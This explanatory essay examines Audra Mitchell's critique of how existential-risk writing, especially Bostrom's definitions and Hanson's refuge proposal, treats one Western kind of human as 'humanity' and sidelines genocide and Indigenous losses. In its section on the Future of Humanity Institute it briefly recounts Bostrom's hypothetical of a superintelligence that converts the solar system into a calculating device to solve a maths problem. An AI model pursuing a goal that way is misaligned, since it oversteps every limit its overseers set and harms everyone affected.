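# Audra Mitchell's critique of "humanity" as the subject of existential risk

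## Audra Mitchell and the idea of existential risk

Audra Mitchell is a political ecologist and scholar of International Relations at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario. Since about 2014 they have written on the extinction of plants and animals, ways of life, and human beings. In part of that work, they criticize how academics and journalists write about the end of humanity. Mitchell argues that such writing treats one historically Western kind of human as representative of everyone, treats some forms of destruction as more serious than others, and hides the role that colonialism and capitalism play in them.

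The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Mitchell came to this idea from outside the field, through the study of war, intervention and conservation. Much of the disagreement is about what Bostrom's definition includes and excludes.

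### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts dangers on two scales. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly the danger would affect each member of the group, and here Bostrom allows only two values. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm annihilates its targets or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Crossing the two scales gives six boxes, each with an example from Bostrom:

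| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | an existential risk |

Bostrom also measures risks by their probability, by which he means the best estimate that people can make at the time. The first atomic bomb test counts as an existential risk because some people then feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

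The 2002 definition of an existential risk is one that, if the worst happened, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, keeps both parts but specifies that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so only an early end can count as a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

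"Desirable" is the more troublesome word. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the definition leaves it open to interpretation. The review also reports an objection from global risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that Bostrom's visions of a desirable future rely heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow present human biology. They add that most people alive today would probably not share these visions.

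Because the definition has two parts, a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. Of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, only the "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's name for a later stage at which our descendants far exceed present human capacities. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. On Bostrom's wording, a crunch would be an existential disaster even if people much like us lived in peace and comfort for a million years, because the way to posthumanity would be permanently barred. The definition therefore covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction, where potential means the value that future people, or their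 descendants of other kinds, could realise if no such catastrophe happens.

A catastrophe can also kill enormous numbers of people without being existential. Bostrom excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable too. By the same rule, a pandemic that killed four billion people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and describes such a war or Reich as extremely horrible. But he takes the standpoint of humankind as a whole, from which even the world wars, smallpox and the black plague are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

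Two of the risks Bostrom classifies bear directly on Mitchell's subject. Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as global but endurable, and leaves biodiversity loss off the list of likely bangs. He classes genocide as terminal but local, and his example is the annihilation of several "Indian nations". He therefore rates the destruction of a people as equal in intensity to the end of humanity, and only its scope keeps it from counting as an existential risk. In an interview with the journal Global Policy, Bostrom called existential risk "something that has never happened in all of human history". This is true by definition, though it would be a strange thing to tell a survivor from one of those nations.

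Sorting harms this way does not oblige anyone to care less about genocide. A name for dangers to everyone at once is useful if such dangers exist, and ranking them above other harms would require a further claim about how much the future is worth. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call Bostrom's definitions "techno-utopian" and report that they remain the most popular in the field. Objections to those definitions are therefore still relevant to current work.

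### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. The money came from James Martin, who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of the institute and its founder, only a small portion of that gift went to Bostrom's group. Bostrom's paper on existential risk had come out three years before the institute opened, and the institute developed the concept into a field. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, nonetheless presents the institute as the source of the concept.

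In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) acknowledges bias and recalls that the ethics of human enhancement was a major focus for the institute's first few years, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. The staff then consisted of the director and three salaried researchers. A conference and a book on global catastrophic risks followed in 2008. Around 2010 the enhancement work wound down and artificial intelligence became a main topic. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already listed it as a risk, with the example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to do it.

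Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it claims to have helped start longtermism, effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and points to the companies, government agencies and nonprofits that now work on its questions. Other centers working on existential risk include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

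The statement also lists philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics as examples of the disciplines from which the institute recruited. This helps to explain the distance between the two sides. Mitchell usually works among anthropologists, geographers, historians and Indigenous scholars, who treat the destruction of peoples and of the animals they live with as a central research topic.

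### Mitchell's career and writing

Mitchell holds the Canada Research Chair in Global Political Ecology in Wilfrid Laurier University's political science department and at the Balsillie School of International Affairs. Political ecology is the study of how power and economic arrangements affect land, animals and the people who depend on them. Mitchell's university profile gives their pronouns as she/her or they/them and lists earlier posts at St Andrews (2009–10) and York (2010–15), and a chair in global governance and ethics at the Balsillie School (2015–18).

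Mitchell worked on violence, conflict and international intervention before turning to extinction, according to an older biography, Joseph Camilleri's *Audra Mitchell*. It describes the later research as based on a conviction that violent structures and practices drive ecological collapse. This background shows in Mitchell's tendency to ask who is doing violence to whom, where a conservation biologist might ask how fast species are disappearing. Another biography, Planet Politics' *Audra Mitchell*, mentions that they helped to found the Creatures' Collective, a group of Indigenous and non-Indigenous scholars who work on large-scale ecological harm. It also lists among their projects a challenge to the "racializing dynamics" of mainstream talk about ecological apocalypse.

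The blog Worldly was an early outlet for the new interest. Mitchell's November 2014 post *The meaning of extinction?* announced a radio conversation with Thom van Dooren, who works on the "violent care" that people give to endangered birds. The post is short and does not mention existential risk, but it lists the difference between extinction and death among the topics. That difference became the main subject of a long article two years later.

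Two pieces Mitchell published in 2016 treat "humanity" somewhat differently. In the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, Mitchell asked whom and what extinction happens to, and examined "humanity" as one possible answer. Mitchell also wrote *Planet Politics* with four co-authors, a manifesto on the failure of international politics to deal with ecological collapse. In it, Burke, Fishel and colleagues (2016) write that the collapse "brings new urgency to the claim that 'we are all in this together'". Their "we" is broader than usual because it includes animals and the biosphere, but it is still a single "we". By 2020 Mitchell and a co-author were objecting to stories that present all of humanity as one undifferentiated victim. Mitchell may have changed their mind, but a manifesto by five people is weak evidence of what any one of them thought, so the difference may only reflect who Mitchell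 was writing with.

Mitchell's long article *Is IR going extinct?* appeared online in 2016 and in print in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2017. In it, she discusses "existential risk" by name and argues that scholars of International Relations (IR), the academic study of world politics, have wrongly treated extinction as death on the largest scale.

In October 2017, Mitchell published a shorter essay, *'Posthuman Security'*, on what "security" could mean if human beings were not the only ones to be secured (Mitchell, 2017). It describes "humanity" as an ethical category that people have built and that existing ideas of security separate from everything else. Mitchell writes instead of distinct and irreplaceable worlds. Each world is a particular web of relations among people, other beings and land, and each can be destroyed. Mitchell insists that this way of thinking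 is not anti-human, and has little sympathy for colleagues who would drop human beings from the discussion altogether. But the essay does consider a world without humans, and it suggests giving up the idea of security as perpetual existence "to be ensured at all costs".

Readers familiar with Bostrom can easily misread Mitchell's use of the word "posthuman". For Bostrom, it describes successors with far greater powers, and failing to reach that stage is a disaster. Mitchell uses it mainly for a style of thought that no longer treats the human being as separate from the animals, materials and places around it. Mitchell acknowledges transhumans and cyborgs as one of several strands of that discussion.

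Mitchell's sources also change in the essay. *Is IR going extinct?* relies on theorists of the "inhuman" such as Quentin Meillassoux and Jean-François Lyotard. In the essay, Mitchell says that posthumanist thought owes an unacknowledged debt to Indigenous philosophy, a point they credit to their collaborator Zoe Todd. Mitchell also announces work with Indigenous writers, artists and activists on the meaning of extinction.

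That work shaped Mitchell's texts of 2020. In *Extinction*, an entry for a lexicon of the Anthropocene, Noah Theriault and Mitchell (2020) ask who dies in popular stories of mass extinction. Their main example is a magazine essay on climate change by the journalist David Wallace-Wells. The entry does not mention Bostrom or use the phrase "existential risk". With Aadita Chaudhury, Mitchell also wrote *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, which contrasts white visions of apocalypse with BIPOC futurisms, the visions of the future in the fiction, art and thought of Black and Indigenous people and other people of color.

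Later writers have associated Mitchell's article with Chaudhury with two separate criticisms. *Extinction of the human species* cites it among critics who say that focusing on humanity as a whole, or on hypothetical future lives, can distract from catastrophes that existing peoples are already suffering. *Apocalypse from Below*, a 2024 article in political theory, groups it with green thinkers who hold that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis.

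Mitchell's book *Revenant Ecologies* brings much of this together. It was in its publisher's fall 2023 catalogue and reviewers date it to 2023, but it went on sale in January 2024. The Research Center for Material Culture's *Taking Care Conference* programme had earlier announced it as *(Bio)plurality: Global Extinction and Indigenous Resistance*. Most of the book concerns plants, animals and conservation. But ISRF's *Revenant Ecologies* (2024), the notice for an online launch in September 2024, lists "critically confronting discourses on 'human extinction'" among the ways Mitchell hopes to change global ecological politics.

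The 2017 essay mentions machines, cyborgs and transhumans but does not discuss artificial intelligence, and the lexicon entry does not mention it. Neither text names the Future of Humanity Institute or any similar center. Anyone who applies the critique to fears about AI is extending it beyond these two texts.

Mitchell makes three main arguments across these texts, some of which she co-wrote. First, she argues that writers on human extinction speak for a "we" that is supposed to include every human, but the human they describe is a historically Western one. Second, they treat the end of that "we" as the worst of all losses, which makes the destruction of particular peoples, life forms and worlds look minor, including destruction that has already happened. Third, they depoliticise extinction by presenting it as natural or as everyone's doing, which obscures who caused it and who gains from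 it.

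## How one kind of human comes to stand for everyone

Mitchell's first argument concerns the all-inclusive "we", or universal subject, in whose name people make claims about danger and duty. It began as a fairly mild question in Mitchell's 2016 article *Beyond Biodiversity and Species*. Scientists and journalists mostly discuss the current mass extinction in terms of the decline of species and biodiversity. Mitchell contends that extinction also produces other "subjects", roughly the beings and groups it happens to. Mitchell considers "humanity" alongside species, "unloved" subjects, and subjects that are absent or have no relations with others, and looks for exclusions and inequalities in how each is usually discussed.

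On this view, warning about the end of humanity helps create the group said to be in danger, by treating several billion people with very different lives as a single potential victim. But a category can exclude some people without representing one particular kind of human, and the article's abstract mentions neither race nor existential risk.

Black and decolonial thinkers had already made the stronger claim. As Chipato and Chandler (2023) recount in *After the end of the world?*, the theorist Sylvia Wynter distinguishes the human species from "Man", a Western bourgeois conception of the human that "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". People who try to secure humanity's well-being may therefore secure Man's instead without noticing. Wynter keeps the idea of the human but writes of different "genres of being human", so the criticism still depends on a wider "we" that Man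 misrepresents.

### The genre and its "white futures"

In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) direct this kind of criticism at the whole genre of popular writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological apocalypse. Its writers are scientists, political scientists and journalists who identify the gravest threats and offer strategies to protect the future of "humanity". The article also aims to set BIPOC futurisms against the genre's visions of the future, but the criticism does not depend on this.

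Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that writers in the genre say they want to protect everyone's future, but describe a protected or rebuilt future in terms of the institutions of societies like their own, which they treat as the high point of human development. Peoples who live otherwise appear as an earlier phase of that development, or as a means of recovering it. These writers would therefore secure the future of one kind of society, and the word "humanity" hides the substitution. Mitchell and Chaudhury conclude that the genre's assumptions reveal its motive to be "securing white futures" rather than a general concern with futures.

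Mitchell's critique moves from what a text assumes to what its author wants, which does not follow. A Victorian missionary could sincerely want to save everyone and still have a provincial idea of salvation. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, summarizes the claim without the motive, as a charge of "false universalism" that can be true of writers who mean well. In this version, talk of a climate apocalypse often expresses the particular fears of prosperous people in the Global North and sidelines environmentalists in the Global South.

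When Mitchell and Chaudhury call a future "white", they seem to be referring mainly to a social order that Europeans and their settler descendants built, and only secondarily to skin color. They apply the word to a logic as well as to people, and treat whiteness as something that could regenerate after a catastrophe. They associate it with "existing power structures" and with a picture of contemporary society "defined in Euro-centric terms".

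Treating whiteness as a social order makes any plan to restore industrial society a plan to restore whiteness almost by definition, whoever does the restoring. The conclusion then adds little to the claim that the genre is Eurocentric. It would add a great deal if whiteness meant race in the ordinary sense, but it would then need evidence that these writers care which race survives.

Chipato and Chandler discuss *Planet Politics*, the 2016 manifesto that Mitchell co-wrote, among approaches that other critics accuse of ignoring Indigenous and Black thinkers or of appropriating their ideas to salvage the existing world. One of those critics, Delf Rothe, complains that such approaches value other forms of knowledge only so far as they help white people survive. Yet the manifesto calls for "multiple world views and lifeways." The charge is easily extended to new targets, so it needs checking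 against what particular authors wrote.

### Hanson's refuge

The argument became a direct exchange with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that came out of the Future of Humanity Institute's early work. In the manuscript version, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007), he considers how humanity might recover from a disaster that kills nearly everyone.

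Hanson starts from the statistics of disasters. For many kinds, the chance that a disaster exceeds severity s is proportional to s^(−α), and when α is below 1, most of the expected harm comes from the few largest events. He uses an α of 0.41 for war deaths. He then supposes that people vary a lot in how well they can withstand a disaster, so that even a very bad one would probably leave some survivors, and he assumes that humanity needs a hundred of them living close together. He notes that groups of about seventy people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive is about one in 500,000. Halving the number of survivors that humanity needs would multiply this chance by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75, so anything that helps a very small group to carry on is valuable.

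Hanson considers a refuge the most obvious measure. He imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to monitor the surface and block entry. A hundred people cannot support an industrial society, their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would have little practical use. They might have to begin by hunting and gathering. Hanson therefore tentatively suggests that planners "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and include the tools of both. The occupants would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully in the refuge" and come out only at the right moment. To keep their skills fresh, they could perhaps rotate in from "a well protected region where they practiced simple lifestyles". He also proposes testing refuges by isolating real people near them for long periods.

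Mitchell and Chaudhury call this "a stunning display of white possessive logic". They write that Hanson "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving living Black and Indigenous people and other people of color, and using them as instruments, so that whiteness can regenerate. In their view, many writers on the end of the world treat such people as "instruments or objects of sacrifice".

In a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the proposal to suggesting an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide for a long hike through a remote area. Listeners would assume the hiker meant to hire the guide. Hanson says he likewise meant to hire skilled foragers and farmers, "compensating them as needed to gain their consent", and did not much care about their race or that of the people who would repopulate the world. He asks how repopulating the world with people of color would promote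 whiteness.

Hanson's passage does not support the charge of enslavement. It mentions no force, ownership or unpaid work, and "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" most naturally describes self-control, which a submarine crew also needs. A commenter on the blog post suspected that Mitchell and Chaudhury had imagined someone else doing the disciplining. Their phrase "quite literally" is odd for a reading that depends on what Hanson left out. "Objects of sacrifice" also doesn't fit a plan in which the foragers live and nearly everyone outside the refuge dies.

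Their suspicion has some basis, though. The chapter doesn't mention pay, consent or force, and Hanson brought up hiring only in his reply. In the chapter he uses the same verb, "stock", for people and for supplies. He doesn't explain who would protect the "well protected region", or whether its inhabitants could give up their simple lifestyles. Mitchell and Chaudhury's quotation, as Hanson reproduces it, stops just before the sentence describing this region. That sentence sounds more like a description of a reserve than anything they do quote, although the rotation it describes also counts against imprisonment. The comparison with a hiking guide is generous, because a hike ends after a few weeks, whereas people in the refuge might spend long periods in isolation for the sake of somebody else's plan.

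Hanson treats everyone as a means to an end, which readers may find chilling but which is not a view about race. Elsewhere in the chapter, he considers whether a sperm bank and better genetic technology could reduce the population needed after a collapse, "perhaps down to a single fertile female".

Hanson's question about whiteness partly misses Mitchell and Chaudhury's point, because he takes the word to mean ancestry. As they use it, the descendants of foragers could restore whiteness by restoring industrial society. Their conclusion is then free of contradiction, but it describes an economic and political order and doesn't show whom Hanson wants to live in it.

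### Foragers as an early stage

A weaker claim holds up much better, that Hanson's chapter treats foragers as an early stage in a sequence leading to industrial society. Mitchell and Chaudhury weaken their case for it with details that don't match Hanson's manuscript. They report that, by Hanson's calculation, a hundred survivors could return to the "hunter-gatherer stage" within 20,000 years and then progress. In the manuscript, the survivors start as foragers and, once they could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, would need 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity. Mitchell and Chaudhury also attribute four "progressions" to Hanson, where the manuscript has "four key growth modes": animals with larger brains, then hunter-gatherers, farmers and industry.

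Hanson tells history as a series of accelerations in growth. He expects survivors of a catastrophe to "retrace the growth path of our human ancestors", and he would recruit living foragers because they know how to live at the beginning of that path. He thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether the return to "our current level of development" takes a thousand years or a hundred thousand. He does not consider that the survivors might prefer to go on foraging.

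In Hanson's defense, the small size of the group would limit a hundred engineers as much as a hundred foragers. He also thinks foragers' skills would be more useful in the refuge than the contents of a rich country's warehouses, and he compares a refuge full of modern goods to the inappropriate medicines and computers that charities often send to poor countries. He doesn't simply look down on foragers, then, but he could admire their skills and still think of them as belonging to the past.

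Pitcher (2022), in *The Popular Culture of Extinction and the Racialisation of Survival*, finds the same habit in different material, mainly television survival shows. Present-day small-scale societies are as far from prehistory as any other society, yet people often see them as "living fossils". Pitcher argues that when Westerners imagine their own survival, they treat Indigenous people both as a picture of the prehistoric past and as forerunners of life after the collapse. Hanson's refuge fits this description closely. Evidence from television cannot show how common the habit is among existential risk researchers, but it suggests that Mitchell and Chaudhury did not invent it.

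Pitcher also gives an example of the universal subject narrowing to a single nation. The British protest group Extinction Rebellion opened its founding declaration with a warning to "humanity", and within three sentences it was listing "this nation, its peoples" among the things "we" hold dear. Pitcher accepts that the group did this for strategic reasons, and that the resulting picture of a privileged, white activist may be unintended. This version of the argument is more careful than the one about securing white futures, and nearly as strong.

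### A definition that names no culture

A defender of the field can reply that Hanson is one economist with one odd proposal, and that Bostrom's definition of existential risk mentions no particular culture and covers everyone. This reply succeeds for extinction. An asteroid that killed all humans would kill foragers and bankers alike, whatever the opinions of the person who warned of it, so "everyone" is the correct answer when Theriault and Mitchell ask who is doing the dying in this case.

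The reply is less effective for the other half of the definition, the loss of potential for desirable development, because somebody has to decide which development is desirable. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp return to how Bostrom specified desirable development. In 2013 he sorted existential catastrophes by their relation to "technological maturity", a condition that allows the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". By this measure too, the peaceful million years of a "crunch" would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom doesn't name a culture in this measure, but some cultures have pursued productivity and control over nature much harder than others.

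Later definitions of existential risk do not specify what a good future would be. The philosopher Toby Ord refers only to "humanity's longterm potential", and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* that the earlier idea of a good future returns in practice. Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe, which they take to mean a permanent reversion to life without agriculture. They find no explanation of why agriculture would make humanity more likely to reach its potential.

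Some peoples today live in roughly the condition that would count as an existential catastrophe if it became universal and permanent, which is better evidence for Mitchell than anything in Hanson's mine example. Ord could answer that the harm lies in the permanence. A species that could only ever forage would be unable to deflect an asteroid or choose another way of life, while today's foragers share a planet with people who do other things. That is a fair answer and implies no contempt for anyone. But the same reasoning should apply if industry spread everywhere and made foraging impossible for good. Humanity would also have lost a way of living, and the standard of technological maturity gives no reason to count that as a loss.

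Bostrom's definition also fits Mitchell's argument badly because its subject is "Earth-originating intelligent life", which, as Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk*, need not be human. The successors might be cyborgs, androids or digital minds. A writer who would accept such successors replacing *Homo sapiens* is hardly protecting a race in the ordinary sense, although the successors might still carry on one civilization's idea of a good life.

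Cremer and Kemp make a complaint close to Mitchell's, but without any claim about race. They argue that the field's dominant approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being) and strong longtermism (we should at least sometimes choose whatever is best for the far future). They think few people hold all three beliefs, and cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, which received 760 responses, 90% of respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. In the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp also added up grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which by that December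 had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential.

Ord writes that once humanity is safe "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. The answer affects which risks people will accept. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming biological limits will see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else will see danger in faster progress.

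*Democratising Risk* offers little evidence about what the public believes. A poll of philosophers is weak evidence of everyone else's views, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They also accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. But they do not accuse anyone of wanting a white future, so they need to prove much less than Mitchell and Chaudhury do.

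In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, ties fears of AI catastrophe to "white crisis", the anxiety of people raced as white when others contest their dominance. Ali suggests that talk of existential risk is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for maintaining that dominance. Ali points to the mostly white, male and Western makeup of the existential risk community and the Christian ancestry of its apocalyptic ideas. This may help explain why its members fear AI, but it cannot settle whether AI is dangerous.

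Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and letting far more people help answer that question through surveys and deliberation. Mitchell's argument raises a problem for this proposal. Suppose a perfectly representative survey of the world's population found a large majority in favor of endless growth and ever more powerful technology. The techno-utopian view would then be representative, and much of the complaint in *Democratising Risk* would no longer apply. But foragers would still be a tiny minority, and the majority would still be speaking for them when it described humanity's potential.

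## Which losses count as the worst

Mitchell's second argument is that comparing disasters by the number of lives at stake makes any destruction short of the end of humanity look minor. A majority can outvote a small people on what humanity's potential is, and a small people also counts for little in such comparisons. Bostrom does rank disasters this way, and his ranking follows from a short calculation.

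### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom begins by assuming that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of a given length and quality does not depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. He says he has chosen the simplest case and could relax these assumptions.

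He then considers what an existential catastrophe would cost. The philosopher Derek Parfit had compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit believed, see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because civilization could otherwise continue for perhaps a billion years. Bostrom supposes that the Earth could sustain a billion people for all that time. This makes 10^18 years of life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^(−8), so cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves, on average:

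10^16 × 10^(−8) = 10^8 lives

By Bostrom's most cautious estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If future minds run mainly on computers, he estimates that there could be at least 10^52 future lives. Given such figures, he writes, one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

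The 2013 article also redraws Bostrom's chart of risks, extending scope over time, up to "pan-generational" harms that affect humanity over nearly all future generations. Genocide stays in the local row, which covers harm to one region or one distinct group. A genocide can take away every future generation of the people it destroys, but the chart has no box for this loss because Bostrom measures duration only for humanity as a whole.

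In 2002, Bostrom described past wars and plagues as "ripples". He acknowledged that they were tragic for the people immediately affected, but argued that they had not much changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species. The 2013 article supports this with a graph of world population on which the world wars and the Holocaust barely show. But a graph of total population would hardly show such losses in any case, because births elsewhere soon make up the number.

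Beard and Torres (2024) still use the phrase, both in the title of their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, and to say that present dangers dwarf every past tragedy. They divide the field into three overlapping waves. The first was transhumanist, and the second, tied to effective altruism, aimed to create as much value as possible. Researchers in the third, more recent wave study global systems and take comparatively little interest in ethics. Bostrom's arithmetic matters mostly to the first two waves. A researcher can study how a volcanic eruption would affect food supplies without accepting any of it.

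### Extinction and death

In *Is IR going extinct?*, Mitchell calls it a "profound category mistake" to treat extinction as "a superlative of death". They find this mistake in everything from Cold War writing on nuclear winter to current talk of catastrophe. Mitchell describes life and death as "ontic", meaning they are facts about particular beings, and extinction as "ontological", meaning it concerns whether beings of a certain kind can come to exist at all. When one whale dies, others can still be born, but the extinction of whales ends that possibility.

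Bostrom would accept part of Mitchell's distinction between extinction and mass death, because he doesn't think of extinction as a very large number of deaths. Suppose that everyone now alive chose to have no children and died peacefully at ninety. Humanity would go extinct without any additional deaths, and Bostrom would still count a loss of 10^16 future lives. But he measures that loss in lives, as he would a massacre, and Mitchell's distinction is a reason to doubt that the same unit can measure both.

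The article recommends an "ethics of gratitude" and openness to new worlds "even in the face of finitude", and does not use this distinction to defend small peoples. Its advice would be odd for people whose world others are destroying. Mitchell defends particular worlds in later work, which treats extinction as something that people do to others.

In a review of *Revenant Ecologies*, Fibisan (2024) reports that Mitchell objects to seeing extinction as "megadeath", Cold War strategists' word for a million deaths, because the term suggests something that merely happens to its victims. Mitchell also criticizes the "uneven value assigned to beings". Conservationists favor charismatic or profitable animals and protect nature for its services to humans, often only certain humans.

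Mitchell's alternative to biodiversity is (bio)plurality, which values the relationships through which different forms of life make one another what they are. Mitchell regards these relationships as irreplaceable. A developer who destroys a wetland may be able to offset the loss of biodiversity by paying for another wetland elsewhere. In Mitchell's view, the second wetland does not make up for the first, because the beings that shared the first have still lost it and one another.

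The complaint about uneven value does not fit Bostrom's arithmetic, at least among humans, because a hunter in the Arctic counts for exactly as much as a professor in Oxford. The claim that some things are irreplaceable is much more damaging to Bostrom, because his sum depends on one good life being able to make up for the absence of another.

### The killing of the sled dogs

One of Mitchell's examples in the book is the killing of qimmit (also spelled qimmiit), the sled dogs of the Inuit in Arctic Canada. Police and other authorities shot thousands of dogs in Inuit settlements from the mid-1950s onward, according to the Inuit leader Pita Aatami, cited in The Star's *Canada apologizes to Inuit communities for mass killing of sled dogs* (2024). The Government of Canada now acknowledges that without the dogs, Inuit could not reach the land or return to their hunting camps and traps.

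People still disagree about the motive. The official justification was public safety, but Aatami and other Inuit leaders told Reuters that the aim was to keep a largely nomadic people in settlements. The police investigated themselves and found no conspiracy. CBC's *Federal government apologizes to Baffin Inuit for sled dog killings, forced relocations* reports that Inuit responded by setting up a truth commission. In its *Thematic Reports and Special Studies 1950–1975*, the commission drew on police records and accounts from about 350 people, including retired officers, and applied Inuit ideas of right and wrong. In 2019 Canada apologized to the Inuit of the Qikiqtani region, which includes Baffin Island, and in 2024 it apologized to those of Nunavik in northern Quebec. CTV News' *Ottawa to deliver apology, $45M in compensation for Nunavik Inuit dog slaughter* reports that, on the second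 occasion, the responsible minister said federal officials had known how much Inuit depended on the dogs and had let the slaughter continue.

Although no species disappeared and most Inuit survived, the killing also destroyed kinship between Inuit and their dogs, and with it Inuit ways of living, as Duffy (2024) explains in another review of the book. Mitchell holds that international definitions of genocide and ecocide miss this loss, and that the norms of the people concerned are a better guide to it.

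Bostrom's 2002 definition of a terminal harm refers to the life that people aspire to, so it describes this case surprisingly well. It fits a hunter who wanted to travel by dog team and whose dogs the police had shot, provided the loss was permanent. The corresponding category in 2013 is "crushing" harm, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Because this wording leaves out what the victims themselves wanted, an official could answer that a house near a clinic and a school had improved the hunter's quality of life. Under either wording, the harm remains local.

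It is debatable whether this world was destroyed or badly damaged. The Government of Canada's *Statement of Apology regarding the findings of the Qikiqtani Truth Commission* (2019) refers to "massive and traumatic disruption to Inuit life and culture". The Qikiqtani Inuit Association's *Qikiqtani Truth Commission* (2019) says that government policies "profoundly and irreversibly altered" the Inuit way of life. Both descriptions allow that something may have survived. Mitchell's interest in the return of eliminated life forms also implies that such an ending need not be final, whereas Bostrom's existential catastrophes are permanent by definition.

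Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar whom Theriault and Mitchell quote, argues that the catastrophe has already happened to Indigenous peoples. Colonial occupation, he says, has forced them to live in "what our ancestors would have likely characterized as a dystopian future", without many of the plants and animals on which their ways of life depended. Theriault and Mitchell think that only very privileged writers could place the apocalypse entirely in the future.

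A risk researcher could reply that nobody can prevent past disasters, and that working on preventable ones implies nothing about how bad the past ones were. This is a fair defense of the field's priorities, but a weaker defense of the remark about ripples, which was a judgment about how much past disasters mattered. Also, people still live in the conditions Whyte describes, so others can still do something about them.

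### Genocide and the long view

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, two scholars of literature and the environment, make a related complaint in their 2021 book *Calamity Theory*. In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a statement for the Heidelberg research center CAPAS, Schuster calls the field's analyses "unnecessarily callous" toward genocides and other mass violence. But Schuster agrees with Bostrom that existential risks need urgent study. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, they object to using an imagined far-future extinction to rewrite the significance of actual colonial genocides. They add that their book concentrates on the field's early model and that many researchers now do more ordinary risk analysis.

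*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* (Schuster and Woods, 2021) takes up an argument by Claire Colebrook, a theorist whom Mitchell also uses. Colebrook argues that intelligence is what Bostrom really wants to preserve, and that only its loss "would count as extinction and not 'merely' as genocide". Colebrook's "merely" does not suit a chart that rates genocide and extinction as equally severe.

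The chapter is more persuasive about timescales. Schuster and Woods object to treating the far end of cosmic history as more important than any other time, including the present. They suggest that it might almost be better to choose an arbitrary middling period, such as a hundred thousand years. A population of a billion over that period would amount to about 10^12 lives, so the same cut in risk would save ten thousand lives on average instead of a hundred million. That would no longer outweigh most genocides. Bostrom could answer that people born after that period matter too, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't.

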